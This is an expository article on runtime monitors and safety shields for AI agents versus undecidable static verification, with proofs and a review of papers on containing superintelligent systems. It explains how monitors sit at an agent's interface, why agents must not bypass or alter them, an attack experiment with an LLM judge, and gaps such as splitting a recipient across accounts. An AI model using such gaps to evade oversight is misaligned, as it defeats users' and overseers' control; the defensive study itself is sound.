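# Finite-state safety shields and the limits of verifying general programs at runtime

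## Checking a program before it runs and while it runs

Program verification checks whether a program that can spend money, delete files or steer a machine will ever do something forbidden, usually by analysing the program's text before it runs. Runtime enforcement checks each action as the program proposes it. An engineer places a small device between the program and the outside world, and the device blocks any action that would break a given rule.

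No algorithm can answer the first question correctly for every program, a limit that follows from work in mathematical logic in the 1930s. Answering the second question often requires only a few bytes of memory and a comparison, and the answer does not depend on how the program works inside. The program, called the agent, may be a short accounting script or a large language model with access to email and a bank account.

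### A payments assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, follows an assistant that sends emails and transfers money on a user's behalf. A slightly simplified version of its rule has two parts. The assistant must never transfer more than 100 in total to one recipient, and it must send nothing, neither money nor email, after the user revokes its access. (Ray's cap starts afresh each day. A cap for all time is easier to follow.)

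To know before launch whether the assistant will always keep this rule, an auditor has to cover every email it might receive, including emails written to mislead it, and every calculation that might follow. If the assistant runs on a language model, nobody can tell what transfers it will make by inspecting its billions of numerical weights.

Checking the next transfer is far less work. The device stores a running total for each recipient and one bit that records whether the user has revoked access. Suppose the assistant proposes to transfer an amount v to a recipient whose total so far is s. If access still stands and s + v ≤ 100, the device lets the transfer through and raises the total to s + v. Otherwise it blocks the transfer and leaves the total alone. A short run might go like this:

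| Event | Anna's total before | Ben's total before | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant proposes 60 to Anna | 0 | 0 | on | goes through |
| Assistant proposes 50 to Anna | 60 | 0 | on | blocked (would make 110) |
| Assistant proposes 50 to Ben | 60 | 0 | on | goes through |
| Assistant proposes 40 to Anna | 60 | 50 | on | goes through |
| User revokes access | 100 | 50 | on | access bit switches to off |
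| Assistant proposes an email to Ben | 100 | 50 | off | blocked |

The reason for a transfer does not affect the shield's output. If an engineer replaced the language model with a random number generator, the shield would still produce the same output for the same proposals.

The device needs a separate total for each recipient, since a single overall total would have blocked the payment to Ben, which the rule permits. It must refuse negative amounts, because a transfer of −50 would lower the total and allow another 50 to be sent. It must also check and update the total in one indivisible step, or two transfers of 60 that arrive together could both be checked against a total of 0. *ToolFence* (2026), a design for language models with tools, addresses this last problem by reserving one use of a permission when it makes the check, before the call is sent. In its example, the user has authorised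 a single payment of $100 to BillPay. The checking device, which contains no language model, compares the proposed call, its arguments and the number of earlier payments with what the user authorised.

### Machines and decidable questions

The payments device has very little memory, and much of the theory depends on how much memory a machine has. A finite-state machine has a fixed, finite number of states and no other memory. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a two-state example for the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The machine starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on rejects every attempt to send.

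The payments device is also a finite-state machine, provided that the user fixes the list of recipients in advance and amounts are whole numbers. With one recipient it needs 102 states, one for each total from 0 to 100 and one for "access revoked", after which the total no longer matters. With two recipients it needs 101 × 101 + 1, or 10,202. That is too many to draw in a diagram, but two small numbers and a bit are enough to record the current state. If the number of recipients can grow without limit, so does the memory, and the device is no longer strictly finite-state. Ray therefore uses a machine that keeps a separate counter for each recipient. The difference is small in practice because, as Schneider points out, real computers have finite memories and the security rules that people actually enforce need only modest storage.

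A Turing machine is a finite-state machine with an unlimited tape that it can read and write. It can, for example, check whether a transaction log of any length contains exactly as many refunds as payments. No finite-state machine can do this, because the difference between the two counts may exceed any fixed number of states. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given unlimited memory. Python is Turing-complete, but the controller of a vending machine is not. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) cites several proofs that idealised transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, are also Turing-complete. The agent in the payments example may therefore be Turing-complete, but the device that checks its transfers does not need to be.

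A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right yes or no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) lists "solvable" and "computable" as synonyms. "Is this program's text longer than 100 lines?" is decidable because an algorithm can count the lines. Questions about what a program does may not be decidable. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) similarly distinguishes between a machine's description, which an algorithm can inspect, and its behaviour.

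Some questions are only semidecidable, which means that an algorithm stops whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. One example is whether the assistant, started on a particular inbox, will ever propose a transfer of 1,000. An engineer can run the assistant in simulation and wait. If it proposes the transfer, the answer is yes, but if it hasn't done so after a year, it still might later. Logicians call such questions Sigma-1. The opposite question, whether the assistant will never propose that transfer, is a Pi-1 question, and the same simulation is sure to stop only when the answer is no.

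### Traces and rules

A trace is the sequence of actions and observations that a run produces. If the blocked proposals are left out, the trace of the run in the table is "60 to Anna, 50 to Ben, 40 to Anna, access revoked". A prefix is a finite beginning of a trace, such as "60 to Anna, 50 to Ben". For a language model with tools, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls and their results as the trace. This excludes the model's internal reasoning, so a device that reads only the trace does not observe or constrain that reasoning.

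A rule, which much of the literature calls a "policy", is the set of traces that the designer permits. Leslie Lamport introduced the two basic kinds, safety and liveness, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* in 1977, and took their names from the theory of Petri nets.

A safety property is a rule for which every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and cannot be repaired by any later steps. Both halves of the payments rule are safety properties. Once Anna has received 110, nothing the assistant does later can change the fact that the total exceeded 100. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) states the condition for a set L of infinite traces. L is a safety property if, for every trace σ outside L, there is a number k such that the first k steps of σ, followed by any continuation ρ, form a trace outside L.

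A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, and no finite prefix can violate it. For example, no finite prefix can violate "every transfer is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a missing confirmation may still arrive later. In Tripakis's notation, every finite sequence σ has at least one continuation ρ that puts the whole trace in L, the set of traces that satisfy the property. Adding a deadline of ten steps turns the rule into a safety property, because an eleventh step without a confirmation violates it.

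"Safety" in this sense describes only the logical form of a rule. "Never email anyone whose name begins with B" is a safety property, though it protects nobody. Many harmful actions also violate no safety property that anyone has written down.

### Verifiers, monitors and shields

A verifier checks a program before it runs. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, describe one called AgentProof, which checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. If the graph passes, no run of it can violate the properties AgentProof checked. But someone has to write out the full graph beforehand, and a language model usually plans its steps as results come in.

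A monitor, such as the payments device, reads the trace as it grows and may block the next action. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that works in a cycle. It suspends the proposed tool call and works out the state that would follow. If that state breaks the rule, the monitor discards the state, blocks the call and returns feedback to the agent. Otherwise, the call runs and the new state becomes the current one.

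A verifier has the program's text, or some model of it, and must reach a conclusion about every possible run. A monitor has only a single run up to the present step, and under Schneider's definition it cannot use what the program might do later or might have done instead. That restriction doesn't hinder the payments monitor, because it can refuse a transfer whatever the totals are, and refusing one sends no money.

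Refusing an action that would break a rule does not always prevent the violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, by Alechina and Logan, gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car breaks no rule until it goes over the edge, but by the time the next metre would take it over, it may be too late to brake. A shield addresses this problem. It is a monitor that an algorithm computes in advance from a rule and a model of the environment, so that a safe action always remains available. For the car, it would forbid driving closer to the edge once doing so would leave too little room to stop or turn. Alechina and Logan define a shield as a finite-state machine that outputs, at each step, the actions the agent may choose from.

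All of these devices work only if the agent cannot bypass them. A sandbox is an environment that cuts a program off from everything outside except the channels its builder provides. For instance, the payments assistant might run on a machine with no bank password and no open network connection. The actuator interface is the fixed set of commands through which the agent can affect anything outside the sandbox, in this case transfer(to, amount) and send_email(to, body). The monitor sits at that interface and must receive every command. The agent must not be able to write to the monitor's memory, because an assistant that could reset Anna's total to zero could pay her without limit.

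### Soundness, completeness and tractability

People who build checkers want them to be sound (nothing unsafe passes), complete (nothing safe is rejected) and tractable (the answer comes in usable time). It is easy to combine tractability with just one of the other two, since a checker can be sound and fast by rejecting everything, or complete and fast by approving everything. Tractability is a separate requirement because a question counts as decidable even if the algorithm that answers it needs a million years. As Mundici and Sieg (1998) explain in *Computability theory*, the theory places no limit on the time or memory a calculation uses.

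Agarwal argues that no procedure for verifying an AI system's alignment can be sound, general and quick at once, though any two are achievable together. "General" here means that the procedure is complete and covers every possible input. For a feed-forward network, a procedure can divide the input space into the regions on which the network behaves linearly and check each one. This is sound and general, but the number of regions grows exponentially. Agarwal counts checking only a bounded range of inputs as sound and quick, but the speed claim is for networks of a fixed size, so it does not show how running time grows with network size. Scoring the system with a learned reward model is quick and applies to any system, but it can approve a bad one. For Turing-complete programs in general, verification cannot be both sound and general, even with unlimited time, because the question is undecidable.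 This limit applies to general procedures, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

The payments monitor meets all three requirements for its own rule. It blocks exactly the actions that would exceed the cap or come after a revocation, using a table lookup, an addition and a comparison. Ray calls a monitor "transparent" when it never alters a run that complies with the rule, which is completeness applied to monitors.

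Runtime checking becomes even harder when a rule contains a term that no simple test can settle. Ray's assistant also has a rule against emailing personal data to recipients outside an approved list, and deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement that can be wrong. In a related experiment on attacks against a tool-using agent, Ray ran 949 episodes with and without a small language model as the judge of each call. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but because some still got through, the judge was not sound. It also blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also keeping the agent useful and capturing the rule's intended meaning.

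General verification fails because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever do something forbidden. Runtime checking is easier because a monitor only has to decide whether the next action is allowed, which it can often do exactly and immediately. But it can check only what the interface and the rule can express. For example, if Anna has two bank accounts and the rule counts each account as a separate recipient, the assistant can send her 200 without breaking the rule.

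## Why no algorithm can check every program for safety

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether some run of it will make a forbidden transfer. If a program V could read any program's text and always stop with the correct answer, an engineer could use V to solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input, and no algorithm can solve that problem.

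### From halting to harm

Take any machine M and any input x. The engineer writes a new program P that works as follows:

1. P ignores its inbox and every other input.
2. P simulates M on x in its own memory, one step at a time, and sends no commands while it does so.
3. If the simulated machine halts, P transfers 101 to Anna, which breaks the cap of 100 in the payments example.

The engineer can write P without understanding M, by pasting the descriptions of M and x into a fixed template. If M halts on x, even after nine million steps, P makes the transfer shortly afterwards. If M runs forever, P never gets past step 2 and transfers nothing. P is therefore unsafe exactly when M halts on x. The engineer gives the text of P to V without running P. If V answers "unsafe", M halts on x, and if V answers "safe", it doesn't.

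A translation of this kind, which turns every case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer, is called a reduction. This one shows that checking programs for safety is at least as hard as the halting problem. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider reach the same conclusion in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* for any rule that forbids particular events. Their model also defines the silence in step 2 precisely. Each program has a private work tape and a separate tape that records the events an outside device can observe, and P runs its simulation on the work tape.

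The usual proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem starts by assuming that some procedure H does. We can then write a program q that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p would halt if given its own text as input. If H's answer is yes, q loops forever, and if it is no, q halts. When q runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about q, which contradicts the assumption.

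This proof appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Many textbooks credit the proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that Turing's paper contains neither the proof nor the problem, and that he designed his machines to run forever.

The theorem Turing did prove is closer to the question of safety. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Replacing "prints 0" with "transfers 101 to Anna" turns this into the safety question. Hamkins and Nenu give a direct proof for printing, which carries over to V without any mention of halting. Let D be a program that takes the text of a program p and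 uses V to check whether p is safe when given its own text as input. D makes the forbidden transfer if V outputs "safe" and stops without making it if V outputs "unsafe". When D runs on its own text, it makes the transfer exactly when V outputs "safe", so V's answer about that run is wrong.

The proof produces a specific counterexample, D, for every candidate verifier. A vendor can add D to a list of known exceptions, but the patched verifier is a new program, and the same construction produces a new counterexample for it. If a verifier runs forever on D, then D never receives an answer and never makes the transfer, so D is safe but the verifier never reports that.

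### Rice's theorem

The reduction does not depend on transfers. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that the same method works for almost every property of what programs compute.

Number all programs, and let φₑ be the function that program e computes. This function may be partial, meaning that φₑ(x) has no value when program e runs forever on x. Let C be any set of partial computable functions, and let I be the set of all numbers e for which φₑ is in C. By Rice's theorem, I is decidable if and only if C is empty or contains every partial computable function.

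The property must therefore depend only on the function a program computes, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. It must also be non-trivial, meaning some programs have it and others don't.

The proof follows the pattern of P. Let u be the function that has no value for any input, and suppose that u is not in C. (If it is, replace C with the set of functions outside it, since an algorithm that decides one set also decides the other.) Because C is not empty, some program b computes a function in C. For any machine M and input x, we can build a program t that takes an input j and first runs M on x. If that run ends, t runs b on j and returns the result. If M halts on x, then t computes the same function as b, which is in C. If M does not halt on x, then t never returns a value and so computes u, which is not in C. An algorithm that could tell whether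 t's function is in C would therefore solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem is about functions from inputs to outputs, while a safety rule is about actions a program takes along the way, perhaps without ever halting. The theorem still applies if the list of actions counts as the output. Let f(x, n) be the program's nth action on input x, with no value if the program takes fewer than n actions. Whether the program ever transfers 101 to Anna depends only on f, and some programs do this while others don't. The same is true of "never emails a customer's address" and "replies to every message". Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and Gumbau Mezquita both apply the theorem to AI alignment, which the next section discusses.

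The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, because two programs of different lengths can compute the same function.

Rice's theorem also doesn't cover behaviour within a fixed number of steps, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. For example, an algorithm can check whether a machine always stops within 100 steps. The machine can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so the algorithm simulates it for 100 steps on every possible string of 100 symbols and sees whether it stops each time. With two possible symbols there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion simulations per second, the check would take about 40 trillion years, but it would finish, so the question is decidable.

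Limiting the number of inputs does not help in the same way. The property "writes no output when given this one input" is still undecidable, because the program P ignores its input and the difficulty comes entirely from the unlimited length of its run.

A checker can test a decidable property in place of an undecidable one if the user accepts some false alarms. Hamlen and colleagues suggest enforcing "eventually terminates" by accepting only programs that terminate within 100 steps. Every accepted program terminates, but the checker also rejects programs that terminate after 101 steps. If a programming language has only one command for moving money, a checker can accept only programs whose text does not contain that command. It would reject every payments assistant, including safe ones.

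### Finding harm and confirming its absence

Sigma-1 and Pi-1 questions have exact definitions in terms of the quantifiers "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). A set A of numbers is Sigma-1 if there is a decidable relation R such that

x is in A if and only if ∃n R(x, n).

It is Pi-1 if there is a decidable relation R such that

x is in A if and only if ∀n R(x, n).

Here n ranges over the natural numbers. The Sigma-1 form corresponds to a search in which an algorithm tests R(x, 0), R(x, 1), R(x, 2) and so on, and stops at the first success.

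To put harm in this form, let n encode a number of steps t and a finite input w, such as a series of emails. Let H(e, n) mean that program e, given w, performs a forbidden action within t steps. An algorithm can decide H(e, n) by simulating e on w for t steps. "Some run of e does harm" is ∃n H(e, n), which is Sigma-1, and "no run of e ever does harm" is ∀n ¬H(e, n), which is Pi-1.

The same method works for any safety property whose violations an algorithm can recognise in a finite prefix of a run. Hamlen and colleagues prove that a search through every finite prefix of a program's runs will eventually reject any program that violates such a property, and will run forever on any program that satisfies it. The search has to interleave the runs, because if it finished one input before starting the next, it could get stuck on a run that never ends. In round n it can simulate the program on the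 first n inputs for n steps each, so it eventually reaches every step of every run.

Deciding whether a program does harm is also as hard as any Sigma-1 question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) defines a complete set for this class (which it calls the computably enumerable sets) as a member to which every other member reduces. A set A reduces to a set B if some computable function g satisfies "x is in A if and only if g(x) is in B". Take any Sigma-1 set A with its relation R. For each x, let g(x) be a program that silently tests R(x, 0), R(x, 1) and so on, and transfers 101 to Anna at the first success. This program does harm if and only if x is in A, so the set of harmful programs is Sigma-1-complete. The program is safe if and only if x is outside A, and every Pi-1 set is the complement of a Sigma-1 set, so the set of safe programs is Pi-1-complete.

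Completeness means that checking the safety of a very short program can require solving a hard mathematical problem. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A few lines of code can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and transfer 101 to Anna if they find an even number that is not such a sum. This program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, and no one proved or refuted the conjecture for more than 250 years.

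When the search finds harm, it returns an input and a number of steps, so anyone can replay that run and check the result. However long the search runs, it can never confirm that a program is safe.

Other methods do confirm safety in some cases. If a program that reads no input returns to an earlier configuration, with the same state and memory contents, it will repeat the same steps forever. If it has done no harm by then, it never will. Hamkins and Nenu observe that such loops are easy to recognise, and that the difficulty of the halting problem lies in machines that run forever without repeating a configuration. The Goldbach program is one of these machines if the conjecture is true, because the number it is testing keeps growing.

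No method can cover all the safe programs, though. Suppose one algorithm stops on exactly the harmful programs and another stops on exactly the safe ones. Running the two alternately on the same program, one step at a time, would show whether it is safe, because exactly one of them would stop. Safety would then be decidable, which contradicts the halting reduction. The search for harm is an algorithm of the first kind, so an algorithm of the second kind cannot exist. Any procedure that accepts only safe programs must therefore miss infinitely many of them. If it missed only a finite number, a programmer could add those to the procedure as a list, and it would then accept exactly the safe programs.

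### Halting on every input and acting infinitely often

Some statements about programs need two quantifiers. "Program e halts on every input" means that for every input n there is a k such that e halts on n within k steps. "Program e acts infinitely often" means that for every n there is a k such that e has acted at least n times by step k. For example, a user might want an assistant that never stops sending weekly reports. Both statements have the form ∀n ∃k R(e, n, k), where R is decidable. Logicians call this form Pi-2.

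Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that looks for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. It outputs one digit for each pair it finds, so it outputs infinitely many digits if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs. If there is a last pair, the program keeps computing forever but outputs nothing more.

Whether a program acts infinitely often and whether it halts on every input are both Pi-2-complete questions. Any Pi-2 statement ∀n ∃k R(x, n, k) can be turned into either one. For the first, a program starts with n = 0 and searches for a k that satisfies R. Each time it finds one, it acts once and moves on to the next n. If some n has no matching k, the program searches forever and never acts again. For the second, a program takes n as its input, searches for a matching k, and halts when it finds one.

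In general, running a program cannot confirm either answer to a Pi-2 question, such as whether the program will always eventually send another report. It may stop after a thousand weekly reports, or send another after a long silence. Even a machine that could look up the answer to every halting question could not decide every Pi-2 question.

| Question about a program | Quantifiers | Class | Answer that a search can always confirm |
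|---|---|---|---|
| Does it do harm within 100 steps? | none without a limit | decidable | yes and no |
| Does some run do harm? | ∃ | Sigma-1 | yes |
| Does no run ever do harm? | ∀ | Pi-1 | no |
| Does it halt on every input? | ∀∃ | Pi-2 | neither |
| Does it act infinitely often? | ∀∃ | Pi-2 | neither |

Turing first proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, which is a Pi-2 question. He then used this result to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0. For a machine M, let Mₖ be the same machine except that it prints a different symbol in place of its first k zeros. M prints infinitely many zeros if and only if every Mₖ prints a 0. Let N be a machine that applies the algorithm to M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and prints a 0 as soon as it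 finds one that never prints a 0. The algorithm can decide whether N ever prints a 0 without running N. M prints infinitely many zeros if and only if N never prints a 0.

An algorithm for questions with one quantifier would thus give an algorithm for questions with two. Repeating this step would give algorithms for questions with three quantifiers, four, and so on. A perfect safety verifier could therefore determine whether any given statement about the addition and multiplication of natural numbers is true.

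### Two meanings of "Sigma-1-complete"

Logicians also apply the term "Sigma-1-complete" to theories, where it has a different meaning. A theory consists of axioms and everything that follows from them by the rules of logic. It is Sigma-1-complete if it proves every true Sigma-1 sentence, which means that its axioms are enough to verify every successful search. When the term is applied to a set of programs, it means that recognising the set's members is as hard as any Sigma-1 problem.

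Very weak theories can do this. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which Raphael Robinson published in 1950, has only seven axioms. They use 0, addition, multiplication and the successor S(x), which is the number after x:

- 0 is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- Every number other than 0 is the successor of some number.
- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
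- x × S(y) = (x × y) + x

Q can prove any particular sum. For 2 + 2, the fifth axiom gives 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) and 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0), and the fourth gives 2 + 0 = 2. So 2 + 2 = S(S(2)), which is 4. Q has no axiom of mathematical induction, so it cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y, although it proves every individual case, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2.

Q is nevertheless Sigma-1-complete. If ∃n R(n) is true, then some number, say 17, satisfies R. Checking this is a finite calculation, and Q's axioms are enough for each step. Q therefore proves R(17), and ∃n R(n) follows.

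The same holds for a program that makes a forbidden transfer at step nine million. The record of its run up to that point is finite, so a single number can encode it. Kurt Gödel's 1931 coding, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, turns the sequence 3, 1, 2 into 2³ × 3¹ × 5², or 600. Q can then prove that the record begins correctly, that each step follows from the one before, and that the last step is the transfer. Hamkins and Nenu use this argument for Peano arithmetic, a much stronger theory that adds induction to Q.

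Q cannot prove some simple "for all" sentences, such as the statement that x + y = y + x for all x and y. It can prove each case separately but cannot combine the infinitely many cases into one general statement. Peano arithmetic adds induction, which makes many such proofs possible, and it proves this statement in a few lines. This raises the question of whether a strong enough theory could prove the safety of every safe program.

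### Safe programs without a safety proof

Let T be a consistent, computably axiomatised theory that includes all the axioms of Q. Consistent means that T never proves both a sentence and its negation, and computably axiomatised means that an algorithm can recognise its axioms. Peano arithmetic and the standard axioms of set theory meet these conditions if they are consistent.

If T proves that a program is safe, the program is safe. Suppose T proved "no run of e ever does harm" but some run of e did harm. Then "some run of e does harm" would be a true Sigma-1 sentence, so Q would prove it, and so would T, since T includes Q. T would then prove both a sentence and its negation, which contradicts its consistency. The same argument shows that every Pi-1 sentence T proves is true.

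A consistent theory can wrongly prove that a program will do harm. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and makes the forbidden transfer if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" therefore creates no contradiction. The resulting theory proves that the program will do harm, although it never does. For each particular number of steps, the theory also proves that the program has done no harm by then. Gödel's original incompleteness theorem excluded such theories by assuming ω-consistency, which is stronger than ordinary consistency. The proof that every provably safe program is safe needs only ordinary consistency.

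T's safety proofs can be trusted, but they cannot cover every safe program. Because T is computably axiomatised, an algorithm can list all its proofs by checking every possible text in order of length. Suppose that T proved the safety of every safe program. Then an algorithm could decide whether any program e is safe by alternating between a search for a harmful run of e and a search for a proof in T that e is safe. Exactly one search would succeed, and its result would show whether e is safe. But safety is undecidable, so there are safe programs whose safety T does not prove. There are again infinitely many of them. If there were only finitely many, statements of their safety could be added to T as axioms, and the same argument would apply to the extended theory.

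Gödel's method also gives a specific example. Let G be a program that searches all the proofs in T for one showing that G itself is safe. If it finds one, it transfers 101 to Anna. Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own text in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses the theorem to show that some programs output their own code.

If T proved that G is safe, G would eventually find the proof and make the transfer. T would then have proved a false Pi-1 sentence, which a consistent theory that includes Q cannot do. So T contains no proof that G is safe. G therefore searches forever and never makes the transfer, so it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita makes the corresponding claim about AI systems for theories that contain Peano arithmetic, but the argument works for any T that includes Q.

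This reasoning shows that G is safe if T is consistent. When T is Peano arithmetic, adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" gives a stronger theory that proves G is safe. The stronger theory still cannot prove the safety of the corresponding program that searches for a proof of its own safety in that theory. A theory whose axioms were all the true sentences of arithmetic would prove every safe program safe, but no algorithm could recognise its axioms, so nobody could reliably check its proofs.

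## What undecidability implies for one particular agent

Several papers conclude from Rice's theorem and the halting problem that nobody can verify an advanced AI system. The full argument has four steps:

1. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will do harm.
2. An advanced AI system can carry out any computation, so this result applies to it.
3. No algorithm can therefore decide whether that system will do harm.
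4. A designer could avoid this only by restricting the system so much that it would no longer count as advanced.

The halting reduction proves the first step. The other three need separate support, and the third does not follow from the first two.

### Five versions of the argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues take all four steps in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They prove the first with the same reduction as the one with the transfer to Anna, using a program that simulates a machine and then runs a routine called HarmHumans. For the second, they assume that a superintelligence (a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human) can simulate every Turing machine, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one command that harms people. They infer that no algorithm can contain it, meaning block it when there is reason to predict harm and let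 it act otherwise. On the fourth step, they accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they make the engineering judgement, without proof, that nobody could restrict a machine in this way if it is meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that engineers should build systems with a guarantee from the start, because nobody can reliably check an arbitrary system afterwards. They assume a judge function that takes a system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every system whether the judge would always return "true".

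*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) derives the trilemma of soundness, completeness and tractability from two separate barriers. Computing the answer is hard, and a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs. Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to machines with finite memory and to systems that modify themselves.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a different result, in which the AI system does the verifying. They call a system safe if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. No system can have all three properties. The simplest case of the proof uses the self-defeating program from the halting problem: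 given an AI system A, the program loops forever if A outputs "halts" and otherwise stops. If A is safe, it cannot output "halts", because that answer would be false, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes A is safe can prove this in a few lines, but A can never report it, so A is not an AGI.

The human's advantage in this example is the assumption that A is safe. Without it, the human has proved only that the program halts if A is safe, and a system that reasons in a formal theory can often prove that conditional statement too. The theorem limits what a safe AI system can answer, but it does not prevent people from proving that a system is safe.

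Alfonseca and colleagues published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. Melo and colleagues posted a preprint in 2024 and later published in Scientific Reports. The other three papers are preprints, posted without peer review.

### A proof for one program

The halting reduction shows that every verifier fails on some program. The third step would need a single program on which every verifier fails, and no such program exists. Any one program is either safe or unsafe, so either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" is right about it, which is why decidability is a useful idea only for infinite families of questions.

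A designer with one program needs to know which of the two answers is right, and a proof would settle that. Some safe programs, such as G, have no safety proof in a given theory, but the designer can choose to build a program that has one.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that many individual programs are predictable despite the halting theorem. They use "busy beavers" to show how hard prediction can be. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts, after writing more symbols than any other halting machine with the same number of states. When they wrote, the best five-state machine known halted after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a proof, checked by the proof assistant Coq, that any five-state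 machine that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps. No general algorithm exists for such questions, so the collaboration combined several methods and wrote separate proofs for the hardest machines.

The example also supports the pessimists to some extent. A five-state machine with two symbols has only ten instructions, yet this problem took decades to solve. Even tiny programs can be very hard to analyse if nobody designed them with a proof in mind.

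The second step is also weaker than it seems, because a Turing-complete agent can still have a simple safety proof. Suppose the payments assistant can run any Python program, but can move money only through a command that rejects any transfer over the cap. No transfer will exceed the cap, even though nobody can predict everything the assistant will compute.

The superintelligence that Alfonseca and colleagues describe is different, because it can run any program that appears in its input, including programs that call HarmHumans. No algorithm can decide for every input whether this one agent will do harm. But it is easy to show that the agent is unsafe, because some inputs make it call HarmHumans. A designer who wanted a safe agent would have to remove that command or put a check in front of it.

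### Programs built to have a proof

Melo and colleagues describe how to build an unlimited number of verified systems. An engineer starts with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Any system built from these components by applying these operations a finite number of times also has the property.

For example, to enforce the payments cap, let pay(to, v) be a transfer command with the payments monitor's running totals and cap check built in. Programs are built from this command and any calculations that neither move money nor alter the recorded totals. They can be combined by running one after another, choosing between two with a test, or repeating one. If the parts keep every total within 100, so does the combination. By induction, every program built this way obeys the cap, including programs that simulate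 arbitrary Turing machines and programs that never stop.

Melo and colleagues add a requirement that the system must always halt, because their judge examines a finished output and an endless run may never produce one. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally stops when it produces a special end-of-text token. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so the surrounding software cuts it off after a fixed number of tokens. But an agent that calls the model again and again in a loop may still run forever. They suggest a counter that ends the whole loop, or a utility function

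U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. The counter stops any program. The cost works only if the system really maximises U, and whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers specified is the question that Melo and colleagues set out to answer.

They also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. This is true only if input length is also limited. Consider a program that takes a number t, simulates a machine M for t steps, and transfers 101 to Anna if M has halted by then. The program halts on every input, but some input makes it harmful if and only if M halts. If every input has exactly L bits, a verifier can try all 2ᴸ of them, as Melo and colleagues propose for neural networks. The cap proof requires neither guaranteed halting nor a limit on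 input length.

Proof-carrying code separates finding a proof from checking it. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied it to packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system's kernel. The kernel publishes a safety rule that covers, for example, which memory a filter may read and write. The filter's programmer attaches a formal proof that the filter obeys the rule. The kernel checks the proof, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds in the paper's tests, and then runs the filter without further checks. Undecidability does not prevent the kernel from checking the proof, because a proof is a finite text and the kernel only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. If the programmer cannot find a proof, the kernel rejects the filter.

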